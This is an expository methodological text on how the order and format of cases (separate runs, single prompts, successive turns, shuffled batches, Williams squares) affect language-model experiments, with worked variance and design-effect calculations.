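Successive turns cost the most because each call repeats the history, which gets longer with every case. The total repeated input therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of cases. The calls also have to run one after another, whereas separate runs can go out all at once.

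A single prompt saves more input tokens when the instructions are longer, because separate runs repeat them for every case. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models a person's social media posts, about 870 words on average, and asked them to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. Separate runs for each item repeat the posts 60 times, or roughly 52,000 words per person. Studies with moral vignettes usually have long cases and short instructions. With 40 tokens of instructions and ten vignettes of 200 tokens, separate runs need 2,400 input tokens and a single prompt needs 2,040. Presenting the vignettes in successive turns, with five-token answers, needs 11,625. For such a study, saving tokens is a weak reason to put all the cases in one prompt.

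### Setting up the runs in MacBehaviour

*MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024) presents a package for the statistics language R that handles both separate runs and successive turns. The researcher prepares a spreadsheet with one row per case and the columns Run, Item, Condition and Prompt. Rows with the same run number go into the same conversation, so the researcher can switch to separate runs by giving every row its own number.

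In a shared conversation, the package sends the first prompt, adds the model's answer to the message list, appends the second prompt and sends the whole list. A setting called randomItem shuffles the cases within each run. The package disables the setting that requests several answers to the same prompt at once, because multiple answers would split the conversation into branches. It can also check beforehand whether the last turn, with all its history, will fit within the model's input limit. The results file records the turn in which each case appeared and the exact messages sent, which researchers need to look for order effects afterwards.

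English speakers tend to take an invented name like Corla for a woman's and one like Corlak for a man's. Duan and colleagues tested the package by checking whether models choose pronouns in the same way when they complete a sentence. In a shared conversation, GPT-3.5 used a feminine pronoun for 64% of the names ending in an open syllable, like Corla, and 34% of the others. In separate runs, it did so for 68% and 8%. The gap doubled from 30 to 60 points with separate runs. It also grew from 27 to 51 points in Llama 2 7B and from 21 to 29 in Vicuna 13B.

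All three models are now outdated, and the two formats differed in more than the conversation history. The shared conversation gave the instructions in a separate first turn and told the model that the fragments were unrelated, while the separate runs put the instructions and the fragment in one message. Still, a researcher who wanted to know the size of the effect, not just whether it exists, would have reached quite different answers in the two formats.

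### Eight moral and legal studies

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. For most studies, they collected 100 responses from each model. Those models are long out of use, so their answers are only of historical interest, but the method is still a good example of matching the format to the procedure used with human participants.

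Some of the original experiments had a within-subject design, in which each participant judges several cases or conditions. For these, the researchers kept the conversation history within each run. In a study of deception, for example, each run went through three stories. For each story, the software randomly chose a version in which deceiving someone seemed forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The model received the earlier questions and its answers along with each new story, and the researchers cleared the history before the next run.

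Where human participants had filled in a page of questions before submitting it, the models answered in bulk, giving all their answers in one response. One study asked for agreement with ten statements about a single vignette, and the models returned a list of numbers. These older models often gave too many numbers, too few or none. In one study with bulk answers, only 28 of Gemini Pro's 100 responses were usable. Losing responses can bias a result if some orderings cause more failures than others, so it is worth counting the failures for each ordering.

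For the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to values such as care and loyalty, Almeida and colleagues shuffled the items for each run. In half of the runs, they also reversed the answer options of a question about political orientation. An earlier study had found that a GPT-3 model called itself conservative with the options in one order and liberal in the other, and that this answer affected its later answers. Almeida and colleagues did not find this. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 always chose "moderate", and Gemini Pro chose it in 42 of 47 valid responses. The order of the options made no significant difference to any item of the questionnaire.

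This is weaker evidence than it seems. "Moderate" was option 4 of 7, which stays in the middle when the list is reversed, so reversing it can't show whether a model prefers the word "moderate" or prefers the number 4 or the central position. Putting "moderate" at the end of the list in some runs would have shown this, though the scale would have looked odd. The political answer also hardly varied, so it had little chance to influence the others. For Claude 2.1, the comparison rested on only 25 valid responses.

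Question order can matter even with a single vignette, as in another of the eight studies. A company chairman starts a profitable programme that will also harm the environment, or in another version help it, and he doesn't care either way. In every run, as in the human experiment, the question of how much blame or praise he deserved came before the question of whether he had acted intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always answered that the harm was intentional and the help unintentional, whereas people were split. Because the order never varied, the data can't show whether asking about blame or praise first contributed to the models' uniform answers.

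The clearest comparison of formats comes from two studies of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a risky act more harshly once it has turned out badly. For example, people blame a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian more than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely. In one study, the model saw only one outcome per run, either bad or neutral. In the other, it saw both in each run and answered the same six questions about each. In the human experiments, seeing both outcomes greatly reduced the difference in people's judgments on most questions.

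GPT-4 followed the human pattern. When it was shown only one outcome, that outcome affected all six of its judgments. When it was shown both, its estimates of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly, though blame and punishment still did. For Claude 2.1, the effect on recklessness fell from 5.2 to 1.9 standard deviations, but the effect on blame rose from 4.5 to 6.4. For Llama 2, nearly all the effects grew. The two studies also differed in that only the single-outcome runs began with a request to estimate the risk. Even so, the models moved in different directions, so a researcher could not have predicted the results of one format by correcting those of the other.

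### Closeness to human answers

Matching the human format can bring a model's answers closer to people's. Kreutner and colleagues used questions from a US election survey that asked respondents to rate how warmly they felt towards 16 groups, from 0 to 100. Ten open models answered as each of the 7,530 respondents. The researchers measured how far, on average, the simulated answers within a demographic group would have to move to match the distribution of the real ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, the distance was 14.7 points when the questions were asked in separate runs, 14.2 in successive turns and 13.6 in one prompt. The distance was smaller with a single prompt than with separate runs for eight of the ten models, and smaller with successive turns than with separate runs for nine.

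The gain was largest for feelings towards gays and lesbians, where the other questions drew Llama's answers towards the middle of the scale, as in the human data. The real respondents had also rated one group after another. But the format hardly affected how well the models predicted individuals, and two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, matched the human distribution less closely with one prompt than with separate runs. Kreutner and colleagues recommend a single prompt as the default for surveys with long descriptions of the respondent, after testing it on the model and task.

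The format can also change the answer to a study's main question. Di Cursi and colleagues tested whether a person's posts help a model predict that person's personality. With all the items in a single prompt, the posts seemed to help Llama 3.1 8B a lot, reducing its average error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 points on a five-point scale. Across the four older models tested, the benefits were generally smaller when each item was run separately.

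### What shuffled batches gain

A compromise is to split the cases into batches, shuffle them and repeat. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du et al., 2025) tested this on a task with known answers, scoring passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. The table shows GPT-4o's results on legal queries with 90 passages each. The figures measure the quality of the resulting top ten, where 100 is a perfect ranking.

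| Presentation | One score per passage | Average of 15 scores |
|---|---|---|
| One passage per call | 44.9 | 46.8 |
| Batches of 30, fixed order | 43.6 | 47.1 |
| Batches of 30, reshuffled | 43.8 | 51.3 |
| All 90 together, fixed order | 43.5 | 48.5 |
| All 90 together, reshuffled | 29.0 | 45.1 |

Batching brought no gain when each passage was scored only once. The improvement came from averaging each passage's scores over several batches, with new members and a new order each time. Korikov and colleagues suggest that the changing context makes the scores more varied, so their errors cancel out better. Reshuffled batches of 30 took 45 calls per query instead of 1,350, and they beat single passages in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, all except Claude 3 Sonnet on the legal queries.

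Batches of 90 were too large, because the models could barely tell relevant from irrelevant passages near the end of the list. The fixed order hid much of this weakness, probably because a search engine had already put the most promising passages first, where the models judged most accurately. A researcher who tests a long prompt only in a convenient order may miss the same problem.

Newer models can benefit from batches too. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, predict how particular people had answered four large surveys. They grouped similar questions into batches and put the easiest first. Compared with one question per prompt, this cut prompt tokens by about 58% on average and raised accuracy in 46 of 48 settings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 50.5% to 55.1% on the World Values Survey when each question came with one of the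 person's known answers. In a batch, however, the model could also see the known answers supplied for the other questions, so the format alone may not explain the gain. Accuracy fell when the researchers put the questions and known answers in random order. Ordering cases from easy to hard may suit prediction, but in an experiment it would confound difficulty with position.

Better rankings of passages don't show that batches make moral judgments more accurate, because moral judgments have no answer key. Batches can also shift the scores overall. When Claude 3 Sonnet and Nova Pro scored all the passages together in the fixed order, they gave most of them much lower scores than when they saw each one alone. Researchers should therefore not compare average ratings from batches with average ratings from separate runs.

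### Choosing a format

When each case is presented in a separate run, a difference between two cases cannot come from the order in which the model saw them. The researcher can also add a case later without rerunning the others. But separate runs do not replicate a human study in which each participant saw every case, and their answers cannot be matched by participant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman could count how many philosophers gave Push and Switch the same rating. With separate runs, pairing the seventeenth answer on Push with the seventeenth on Switch would be arbitrary unless the prompts for both described the same simulated person.

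A shared session preserves that link and lets the model judge the cases against each other, which may be the purpose of the experiment. People who see both drunk drivers can notice that the two took the same risk. But copying the human procedure does not reproduce the human order effects. A model's earlier answers can shift its later ones differently than people's do, so its average judgments may differ from theirs because of carryover, even if it would judge each case alone as they do.

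The study's question should decide:

- To find out how a model judges each case by itself, use separate runs and vary the order within the case.
- To replicate a human experiment, use the format its participants had: separate runs if each saw one case, one prompt if they had all the questions on a page, and successive turns if the cases came one by one.
- To find out how a model weighs cases against each other, put them in one prompt and vary their order.
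- To measure how one case affects the next, use successive turns and compare the answers with those the model gives when the same case comes first.
- To label a large collection cheaply, use small reshuffled batches, after checking a sample against separate runs.

Separate runs are safer when the question is about the cases themselves and doesn't require the model to see them together.

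## Choosing which orderings to run

A researcher who puts several cases in one prompt or conversation has to choose which orderings of the cases to run. The same applies to the answer options within a case. A good set of orderings can balance the position of each case, which case in a pair comes first, and which case comes directly before which. The table shows what each common set achieves for *n* cases.

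| Set of orderings | Number needed | Position | Which of two comes first | Direct neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 1 | No | No | No |
| All permutations | *n*! | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random shuffles | Any number | Roughly | Roughly | Roughly |
| Reversal pairs | Any even number | Roughly | Yes | Roughly |
| Rotation | *n* | Yes | No | No |
| Williams square | *n* if even, 2*n* if odd | Yes | Yes | Yes |

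A reversal pair is a randomly drawn ordering together with the same ordering read backwards.

Using one fixed order makes sense when the order is part of the procedure the researcher wants to copy. Otherwise it is risky, because additional runs make the averages more precise but don't remove any effect of that order.

Running all permutations is the safest choice and often practical, since four cases have only 24 orderings. Six cases can also be practical when each answer is very short. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, ran all 720 orderings of six answer options for 192 questions on each of three models. That took 138,240 passes per model, but each pass only required reading off the probabilities of the answer letters.

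A small number of random shuffles can spread the cases quite unevenly across positions. If a researcher shuffles four cases four times, a given case has a 9% chance of taking each position exactly once and a 32% chance of never coming first. With 100 shuffles, it has about a 95% chance of coming first between 17 and 33 times.

### Four cases, four orderings

Rotation and the Williams square both get by with four orderings of four cases. Number the cases from 0 to 3:

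| Rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|
| 0123 | 0132 |
| 1230 | 1203 |
| 2301 | 2310 |
| 3012 | 3021 |

Both sets balance positions, but they differ in which cases follow each other. Four cases can form 12 ordered pairs. The rotation contains only four of them (01, 12, 23 and 30), each three times, so case 0 never directly follows case 1. The Williams square contains all 12 pairs once each.

The rotation also puts case 0 somewhere before case 1 in three of the four orderings. In the Williams square, each case comes before every other case in exactly two of the four orderings, because the third row is the reverse of the first and the fourth is the reverse of the second.

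This can matter a lot for a pair like Push and Switch. Suppose a model rates Switch as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants did, 4.2 if Push came earlier and 3.2 if not, and the other two cases have no effect. If Push is case 0 and Switch is case 1, the rotation gives an average of 3.95 for Switch. If the researcher swaps their numbers, it gives 3.45. The average over all 24 orderings is 3.7, and the Williams square gives 3.7 with either numbering.

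If Push affected Switch only when it came immediately before Switch, the rotation's error with the first numbering would be twice as large, because Push comes immediately before Switch three times as often in that rotation as in the full set of orderings.

It helps to shuffle the cases before numbering them for a rotation. The rotation's imbalances depend on the numbering, so they partly cancel if the researcher draws a new numbering for each question or batch of runs. If every run uses the same numbering, the imbalances stay in the result.

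### How to construct a Williams square

The design is much older than language models. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, wanted to compare treatments applied one after another to the same unit of experimental material, when each could still have an effect during the next. For an even number of cases, the square takes three steps:

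1. Shuffle the cases and number them from 0 to *n* − 1.
2. Write the first row by alternating between the low and the high numbers: 0, 1, *n* − 1, 2, *n* − 2, and so on until every number has appeared.
3. Make each further row by adding 1 to every number in the row above, with *n* − 1 turning into 0.

For six cases this gives 015243, 120354, 231405, 342510, 453021 and 504132.

We can see why it works by placing the six numbers around a circle, like a clock face, and counting the steps forward from each case to the next. In the first row the steps are 1, 4, 3, 2 and 5, so every possible step occurs exactly once. Adding 1 to every number moves each case one place around the circle but leaves the steps unchanged. The step from any case A to any other case B therefore occurs at the same position in every row. Each row has a different case at that position, so A comes immediately before B in exactly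 one row.

With an odd number of cases this construction fails. If all the steps were different, they would add up to

$$1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1) = \frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

which is a multiple of *n* when *n* is odd. After a multiple of *n* steps one is back at the start of the circle, so the last case in the row would have to be the first one again. For five cases, the alternating row is 01423, with steps of 1, 3, 3 and 1. The row backwards has steps of 4, 2, 2 and 4, which are exactly the missing ones. The solution is to use the five rows and their five reversals. In these ten orderings, every case directly follows every other twice. This is the general rule that Williams gives: *n* orderings for an even number and 2*n* for an odd one. For three cases the rule saves nothing, because the six orderings are all there are.

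The rule has exceptions. In *Some New Row-Complete Latin Squares*, Archdeacon, Dinitz and colleagues (1980) constructed single squares for 9, 15, 21 and 27 cases in which every case directly follows every other once. They give 9 as the smallest odd number for which this is possible. Mathematicians have since proved that such squares exist for every number that is not prime. These squares are little help for most studies, because in nine orderings one case of any pair must come before the other at least five times. An equal split requires an even number of orderings. For each of nine cases to also appear equally often in every position, the number of orderings must be a multiple of nine, so at least 18 are needed.

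Sailer's *williams* documents a function in the statistics language R that generates these squares, with examples for three and ten cases.

A Williams square balances only direct neighbours. In the four-case square, cases 0 and 2 are never exactly two places apart, and neither are 1 and 3. If a case might also influence the next but one, one remedy is to use a design that balances the effects of all earlier cases. Williams describes such designs for when the number of cases is a prime or a power of a prime, such as 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9, provided that the effects simply add up. They use *n*(*n* − 1) orderings, which means 12 for four cases and 42 for seven.

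The less demanding remedy is to change the first row. For six cases, Yuan and Yuan give 021453 as an alternative to 015243. The remaining rows again come from adding 1, and direct neighbours are just as well balanced, but 24 of the 30 ordered pairs now occur two places apart, compared with 12 in the usual square. Yuan and Yuan also give first rows for eight cases (01362754) and ten cases (0137492865).

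### Precedence cycles

Researchers who test models on multiple-choice questions usually rotate the options so that a preference for a letter or position averages out. But Yuan and Yuan proved that one kind of order effect is the same under every rotation.

Three options form a precedence cycle if A benefits from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. No option benefits from a particular position or from coming early in general, since what A gains by preceding B it loses by preceding C. If the options are written around a circle, the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB run in the same direction from different starting points, and the other three orderings run in the opposite direction.

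Suppose that the cycle raises the probability of option A to 50% in one direction and lowers it to 30% in the other:

| Direction | Orderings | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | ABC, BCA, CAB | 50% |
| Backwards | CBA, BAC, ACB | 30% |

The average over all six orderings is 40%. The usual remedy for order effects is to rotate the cases, but a researcher who runs only ABC and its rotations gets 50%. The usual check, comparing the results of those three orderings, doesn't reveal the error because each one gives 50%.

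The proof for any number of options is short. Let $\varphi_{ij}(\pi)$ be 1 if option *i* comes before option *j* in the ordering $\pi$, and −1 if it comes after. Let $B_{ij}$ be the benefit when *i* comes before *j*, with $B_{ji} = -B_{ij}$. The part of the result that depends on which of two options comes first is

$$f(\pi) = \sum_{i<j} B_{ij}\,\varphi_{ij}(\pi).$$

A rotation by one place moves the first option, *i*, behind all the others. Its comparisons with them change from 1 to −1, and all other comparisons stay as they were. The result therefore changes by

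$$-2\sum_{j} B_{ij}.$$

In a precedence cycle, each option's gains and losses add up to zero, so this sum is zero and rotating the list doesn't change $f$. Reversing the list changes the sign of every $\varphi_{ij}$ and thus of $f$. If a set contains the reversal of each of its orderings, the cycles cancel exactly.

Three options have only one independent cycle of this kind. In general, *n* options have (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2, which is 3 for four options, 10 for six and 36 for ten.

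What a set fails to average out is exactly what it fails to detect. Let $\mu$ be the average result over all *n*! orderings, and let $\hat\mu_D$ be the average over the *m* orderings of a set *D* built from a random starting order. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(\pi)-\mu\|^2}_{\text{total order variance}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\pi\in D}\|f(\pi)-\hat\mu_D\|^2}_{\text{differences within the set}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_D-\mu\|^2}_{\text{error of the set's average}}$$

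Here $f$ is the full result, including every kind of order effect. In the example, the probability of A is always 10 points away from its overall average, so the total variance is 100 squared points. The probability is the same in all three rotations, so averaging over them removes none of this variance, and all 100 squared points remain as error. A researcher who averages over rotations should therefore check the result with orderings outside that set, and reversing the list is the obvious choice.

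### The variance that each set leaves

How much this matters depends on how strong such cycles are in real models. Yuan and Yuan tested seven open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters on 500 six-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. For each question, they drew random starting orders, built sets of six orderings from them and averaged the model's probabilities for the options over each set. They then used 64 random orderings as a reference to estimate how far each average was from the average over all 720 orderings.

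The table shows the percentage of the total order variance that remained. "Two-step rotation" is a set of orderings made by rotating the list two places at a time and adding the reversals. It balances the positions of the options and which of any two comes first, but not which options are next to each other.

| Model | Reversal pairs | Rotation | Two-step rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
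| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.6 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 12.4 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 15.1 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-3-30B | 12.5 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.0 | 11.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Six different random orderings leave 16.6% on average, whatever the model. The Williams square did much better, and it beat rotation on all seven models. For Qwen3.8-27B, the six orderings of the Williams square came as close to the full average as about 19 random orderings would, while the six rotations came only as close as about seven.

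The two-step rotation comes nearly as close as the Williams square, so most of the improvement over plain rotation seems to come from including the reversals, and a little from balancing neighbours. The two sets of orderings also differ in other ways, so the small gap between them does not measure the effect of neighbours alone.

Rotation did worse as the lists got longer. With ten options, it left 15.5% of the variance on Qwen3.8-27B, and on six of the seven models it left more variance than ten random orderings did. These comparisons use 200 questions per model, and some of the differences are tiny. The Williams square left between 2.5% and 5.0%. The alternative first row did slightly better than the usual one on all seven models with either eight or ten options, and on five of the models with six options.

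In another test, five of the models chose the best of four candidate answers, and Yuan and Yuan computed the results for all 24 orderings. The Williams square again left the least variance on every model. On Qwen3.8-27B it left 4.9%, compared with 10.3% for rotation and 16.2% for two reversal pairs.

The practical gains are smaller than you might expect from these percentages. A check that uses rotations still picks up 86% to 95% of the order variance, compared with 91% to 98% for a Williams square. The Williams square also made the averaged answer more stable. When Yuan and Yuan started from a different random order, the averaged answer on Qwen3.8-27B changed for 14.2% of the questions with rotation and 9.7% with the Williams square. Across all seven models, the Williams square lowered this rate by 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points.

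Accuracy hardly depended on which set of orderings was run. On 2,000 questions, Qwen3.8-27B answered 64.0% correctly with a single ordering, 68.3% with six random ones, 68.9% with rotation and 69.6% with the Williams square. Averaging over several orderings, however chosen, produced nearly all of the gain. Across the seven models, the Williams square was 0.69 points more accurate than rotation (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.36), but the difference was not significant for any single model.

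Yuan and Yuan had preregistered eight pass-or-fail criteria, meaning that they fixed them before the main test. Five failed:

- The gain in accuracy over rotation reached p = 0.027, but the threshold was 0.01.
- On Qwen3.8-27B, rotation was to do worse than reversal pairs because of precedence cycles. The numbers pointed that way, but p was 0.15 after correction for multiple tests.
- Precedence effects measured with one judging prompt were to improve predictions for another prompt, and they did not.
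- Measurements on a small sample of questions were to predict how much variance each set would leave. The predictions did worse than a formula that ignored the differences between the sets.
- Leaving the cycles out of those predictions was to make them less accurate, but both versions got all eight shared cases right.

The results easily met the main criterion, that the Williams square should cut the remaining variance by at least 20% on the two strongest models. They also met two criteria about predicting when rotation would lose, but these are weak evidence. One counted only the 13 of 84 comparisons for which the researchers had made a prediction, and on the other, making the same guess for every model would have done better than the researchers' predictions.

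The failures affect the explanation for the Williams square's measured advantage, but not the advantage itself or the mathematical proof. In the three models for which the researchers ran all 720 orderings, the variance due to cycles was at least as large as the gap between rotation and the Williams square. That fits the theory, but the test designed to confirm the theory failed. Researchers have good reason to prefer the Williams square, since it needs no more orderings than rotation when the number of options is even, but it is unlikely to change their conclusions often.

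### Lists and long sessions

In all these tests, the model read a complete list of options or candidates and gave one answer, with its thinking mode switched off. In a session where the model answers each case before it gets the next, its earlier answers can affect later ones, so the percentages could be quite different.

The blind spot remains, because the proof applies to any number computed from an ordering. In a session with three cases and the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB, the model answers C after A and B, after B alone, and with no case before it, but never after A alone. If A affects the judgment of C more than B does, the average for C will be off, and comparing these three orderings will not reveal the error.

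Sessions are also where balanced neighbours are likely to matter most. The two-step rotation was almost as good as the Williams square for a list of options. For four cases, the rotation's orderings are 0123, 2301, 3210 and 1032, so 1 directly follows 0 twice, while 0 and 2 are never neighbours. If a case's influence fades after one or two others, these orderings give some carryover effects double weight and omit others. The Williams square was designed for this situation, but nobody has yet measured how much variance it leaves in long sessions with language models. Until someone does, researchers can run all 24 orderings of four of their cases and check how close the Williams square's average comes to the average over all 24.

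### Spending a limited budget

Each additional ordering requires another run, and the money might be better spent elsewhere. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) compares running more orderings with storing the model's weights more precisely. People who run a model on their own computer can store each weight in fewer bits, which reduces memory use and the cost of each pass, but rounding the weights can make the model's answers worse.

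They tested two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions with four options. They simulated the rounding and measured how much weight data the computer has to read for each pass, relative to a pass with ordinary 16-bit weights. A pass with 6-bit weights requires 0.39 times as much data, and one with 4-bit weights requires 0.27 times as much. The table shows the best use of each data budget, with the orderings taken from a rotation.

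| Budget per question | Best choice | Accuracy, 0.6B | Accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 to 0.39 | 4 bits, one ordering | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| 0.39 to 0.78 | 6 bits, one ordering | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 0.78 to 1.17 | 6 bits, two orderings | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 1.17 to 1.56 | 6 bits, three orderings | 54.9% | 71.4% |
| 1.56 or more | 6 bits, four orderings | 55.9% | 72.0% |

A single pass with 16-bit weights gave accuracies of 49.4% and 67.4%, so two orderings with 6-bit weights were both cheaper and more accurate. This advantage disappeared below 6 bits. Four orderings with 4-bit weights cost slightly more than one 16-bit pass and were no more accurate. At 3 bits, both models were close to guessing even after averaging over orderings.

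The second ordering gave about half of the total gain from four orderings in the smaller model and more than half in the larger one. Returns diminish more slowly when a model answers mostly by position. With 4-bit weights, Qwen3-0.6B chose the letter A for 78% of the questions, and each further ordering added at least three points. When asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure, it chose A in all four rotations, so each answer received one vote. A majority vote would have been a four-way tie, but averaging the probabilities put the correct answer, flashlights and extra batteries, ahead by 38% to 24%. Probabilities are therefore worth recording where the software provides them.

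Averaging over four rotations still left some dependence on order. Khan and colleagues compared the answer averaged over the four rotations of the original list with the answer averaged over the four rotations of the reversed list. With 16-bit weights, the two differed for 19% of questions on the smaller model and 15% on the larger one. Both averages put every option in every position once, so a preference for certain positions cannot easily explain the difference. A researcher who ran only the rotations of the original list would not detect it.

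The exact thresholds in the table will not carry over to other models. Rounding and reordering usually affect larger models less, and more careful rounding methods do less damage. If the software processes all the orderings of a question together, it reads the weights only once, so extra orderings add very little by this measure. Customers of a commercial model cannot control its weights and usually pay for every token of every ordering.

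Another objection to using fewer bits in an experiment on a model's judgments is that rounding the weights changes the model being studied. Qwen3-0.6B had preferred D with 16-bit weights. Rounding to 4 bits also largely changed which questions had answers that depended on the order. The correlation between the two versions was 0.20 for the smaller model and 0.64 for the larger one, though with 8-bit weights it was at least 0.95 for both. A researcher who wants to use a compressed model should first compare its judgments with the original's on a sample of cases, and cannot reuse a list of order-sensitive cases from one version for the other.

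If only two orderings can be run, the best choice is probably an order and its reverse. In Yuan and Yuan's judging test, the averaged verdict changed less often with such a pair than with two neighbouring rotations on all five models. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it changed in 34.1% of comparisons with the reversed pair and 41.4% with the rotations. If *n* orderings of *n* cases can be run, a Williams square is the natural choice when *n* is even. When *n* is odd, the double square needs 2*n* orderings.

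Any money beyond that should go into more squares with freshly shuffled numbering. Repeating the same square reduces the random variation between runs but leaves its order error unchanged. Adding a second, independently numbered square halves the expected order error, which for Qwen3.8-27B would fall from 5.2% of the order variance to 2.6%.

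## Assigning orderings to groups of responses

After choosing a set of orderings, researchers decide how many runs each one gets. Every run can have its own ordering, or all runs can share one. Many studies use a design in between, such as ten response groups of 20 runs, with one ordering per group. All of these designs can have 200 runs, but their averages differ widely in precision.

### Reasons to fix an ordering for a group

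Some researchers assign orderings to groups of responses to copy a human study. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) gave models the material from an earlier experiment on how people apply rules. That experiment had divided its participants into 36 groups, and Nunes and colleagues picked one of the groups at random for each run, so in principle the models received the material in the same arrangements as the people did.

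Fixed orderings also make the prompts easy to reproduce. If a prompt has ten orderings, a researcher can check all ten texts for mistakes and publish them. Fixed orderings aren't essential for reproducibility, though, because software can recreate thousands of random shuffles from a recorded seed (the number that starts the random number generator).

Giving a group of responses the same ordering can also save money. Software can process a shared prompt once and draw many answers from it, and many providers charge less for input they have just processed. The saving is largest when all the cases are in one prompt. If the cases are presented in successive turns, the model's earlier answers become part of the input. Those answers differ between runs, so the inputs soon diverge even if the cases come in the same order.

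Running the same ordering several times also shows how much the answers vary by chance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times each. They point out that researchers cannot separate differences between problems from chance with a single run per problem, and that two or three runs are enough. Similarly, if every run has a different ordering, a researcher needs assumptions about how order affects the answers to separate its effect from chance.

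### The variance of an average

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a case in half of all runs. It may have a 50% chance of answering "yes" in every ordering, or it may always answer "yes" in half of the orderings and always "no" in the others. A hundred runs of one ordering would give about 50% "yes" answers in the first situation, and either 0% or 100% in the second. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast for the wording of a prompt.

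To see how much this matters for an average, write the response of run *r* in ordering *g* as

$$y_{gr} = \mu + b_g + e_{gr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all possible orderings. The shift $b_g$ is the effect of the ordering and has the variance $\sigma_b^2$ between orderings. The deviation $e_{gr}$ is the chance variation of the run, with the variance $\sigma_w^2$ within an ordering. If a researcher draws *G* orderings at random and gives each one *m* runs, the average of all the responses is

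$$\bar{y} = \mu + \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} b_g + \frac{1}{Gm}\sum_{g,r} e_{gr}.$$

The variance of an average of independent quantities is their variance divided by their number. The average contains *G* independent shifts but *Gm* independent deviations, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Gm}.$$

More runs of the same orderings reduce only the second term. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same rule to other choices, such as the wording of the prompt and the model used as judge. The variance from wording shrinks only when the researcher averages over more wordings, and the same holds for judges and runs.

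The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that lies between orderings:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

If every run had its own ordering, the variance of the average would be $(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)/Gm$. Dividing the variance of the grouped design by this gives the design effect:

$$\frac{m\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

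Survey statisticians also use the design effect when they interview several people from each village, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of runs, each with its own ordering, that would give an equally precise average.

In this example, 200 responses have a variance of 0.2 between orderings and 0.8 within them, so the intraclass correlation is 0.2. The last column shows the average standard error from the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of all 200 responses by the square root of 200.

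| Orderings | Runs per ordering | Standard error | Effective sample size | Usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.071 | 200 | 0.071 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.089 | 125 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.155 | 42 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.322 | 10 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.452 | 5 | 0.063 |

With ten orderings, the true standard error is more than twice what the usual formula gives, and with one ordering it is seven times as large. The formula makes the single ordering look like the most precise design because its responses contain no variation between orderings.

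Collecting more responses makes this worse. If the order effects are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval from 20 runs of a single ordering contains the average over all orderings about 58% of the time. With 200 runs it does so 22% of the time, and with 2,000 runs 7%, because the interval gets narrower around a value that may be far from $\mu$. Messing also found that the usual intervals missed the target more often as the number of comparisons grew in judgments from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. In two other applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

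Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, study models that rate the same batch of items many times, and they require the researcher to draw the orders independently. The researcher can shuffle the items anew for each batch, or use a series of balanced squares and shuffle the numbering anew for each square. If the researcher instead shuffles the items once and reuses that order in every batch, the averages approach values that depend on that one shuffle, even though each item had the same chance of getting each position. In the example above, if two researchers each used a single random ordering, the difference between their averages would have a standard deviation of 0.63, even after millions of runs.

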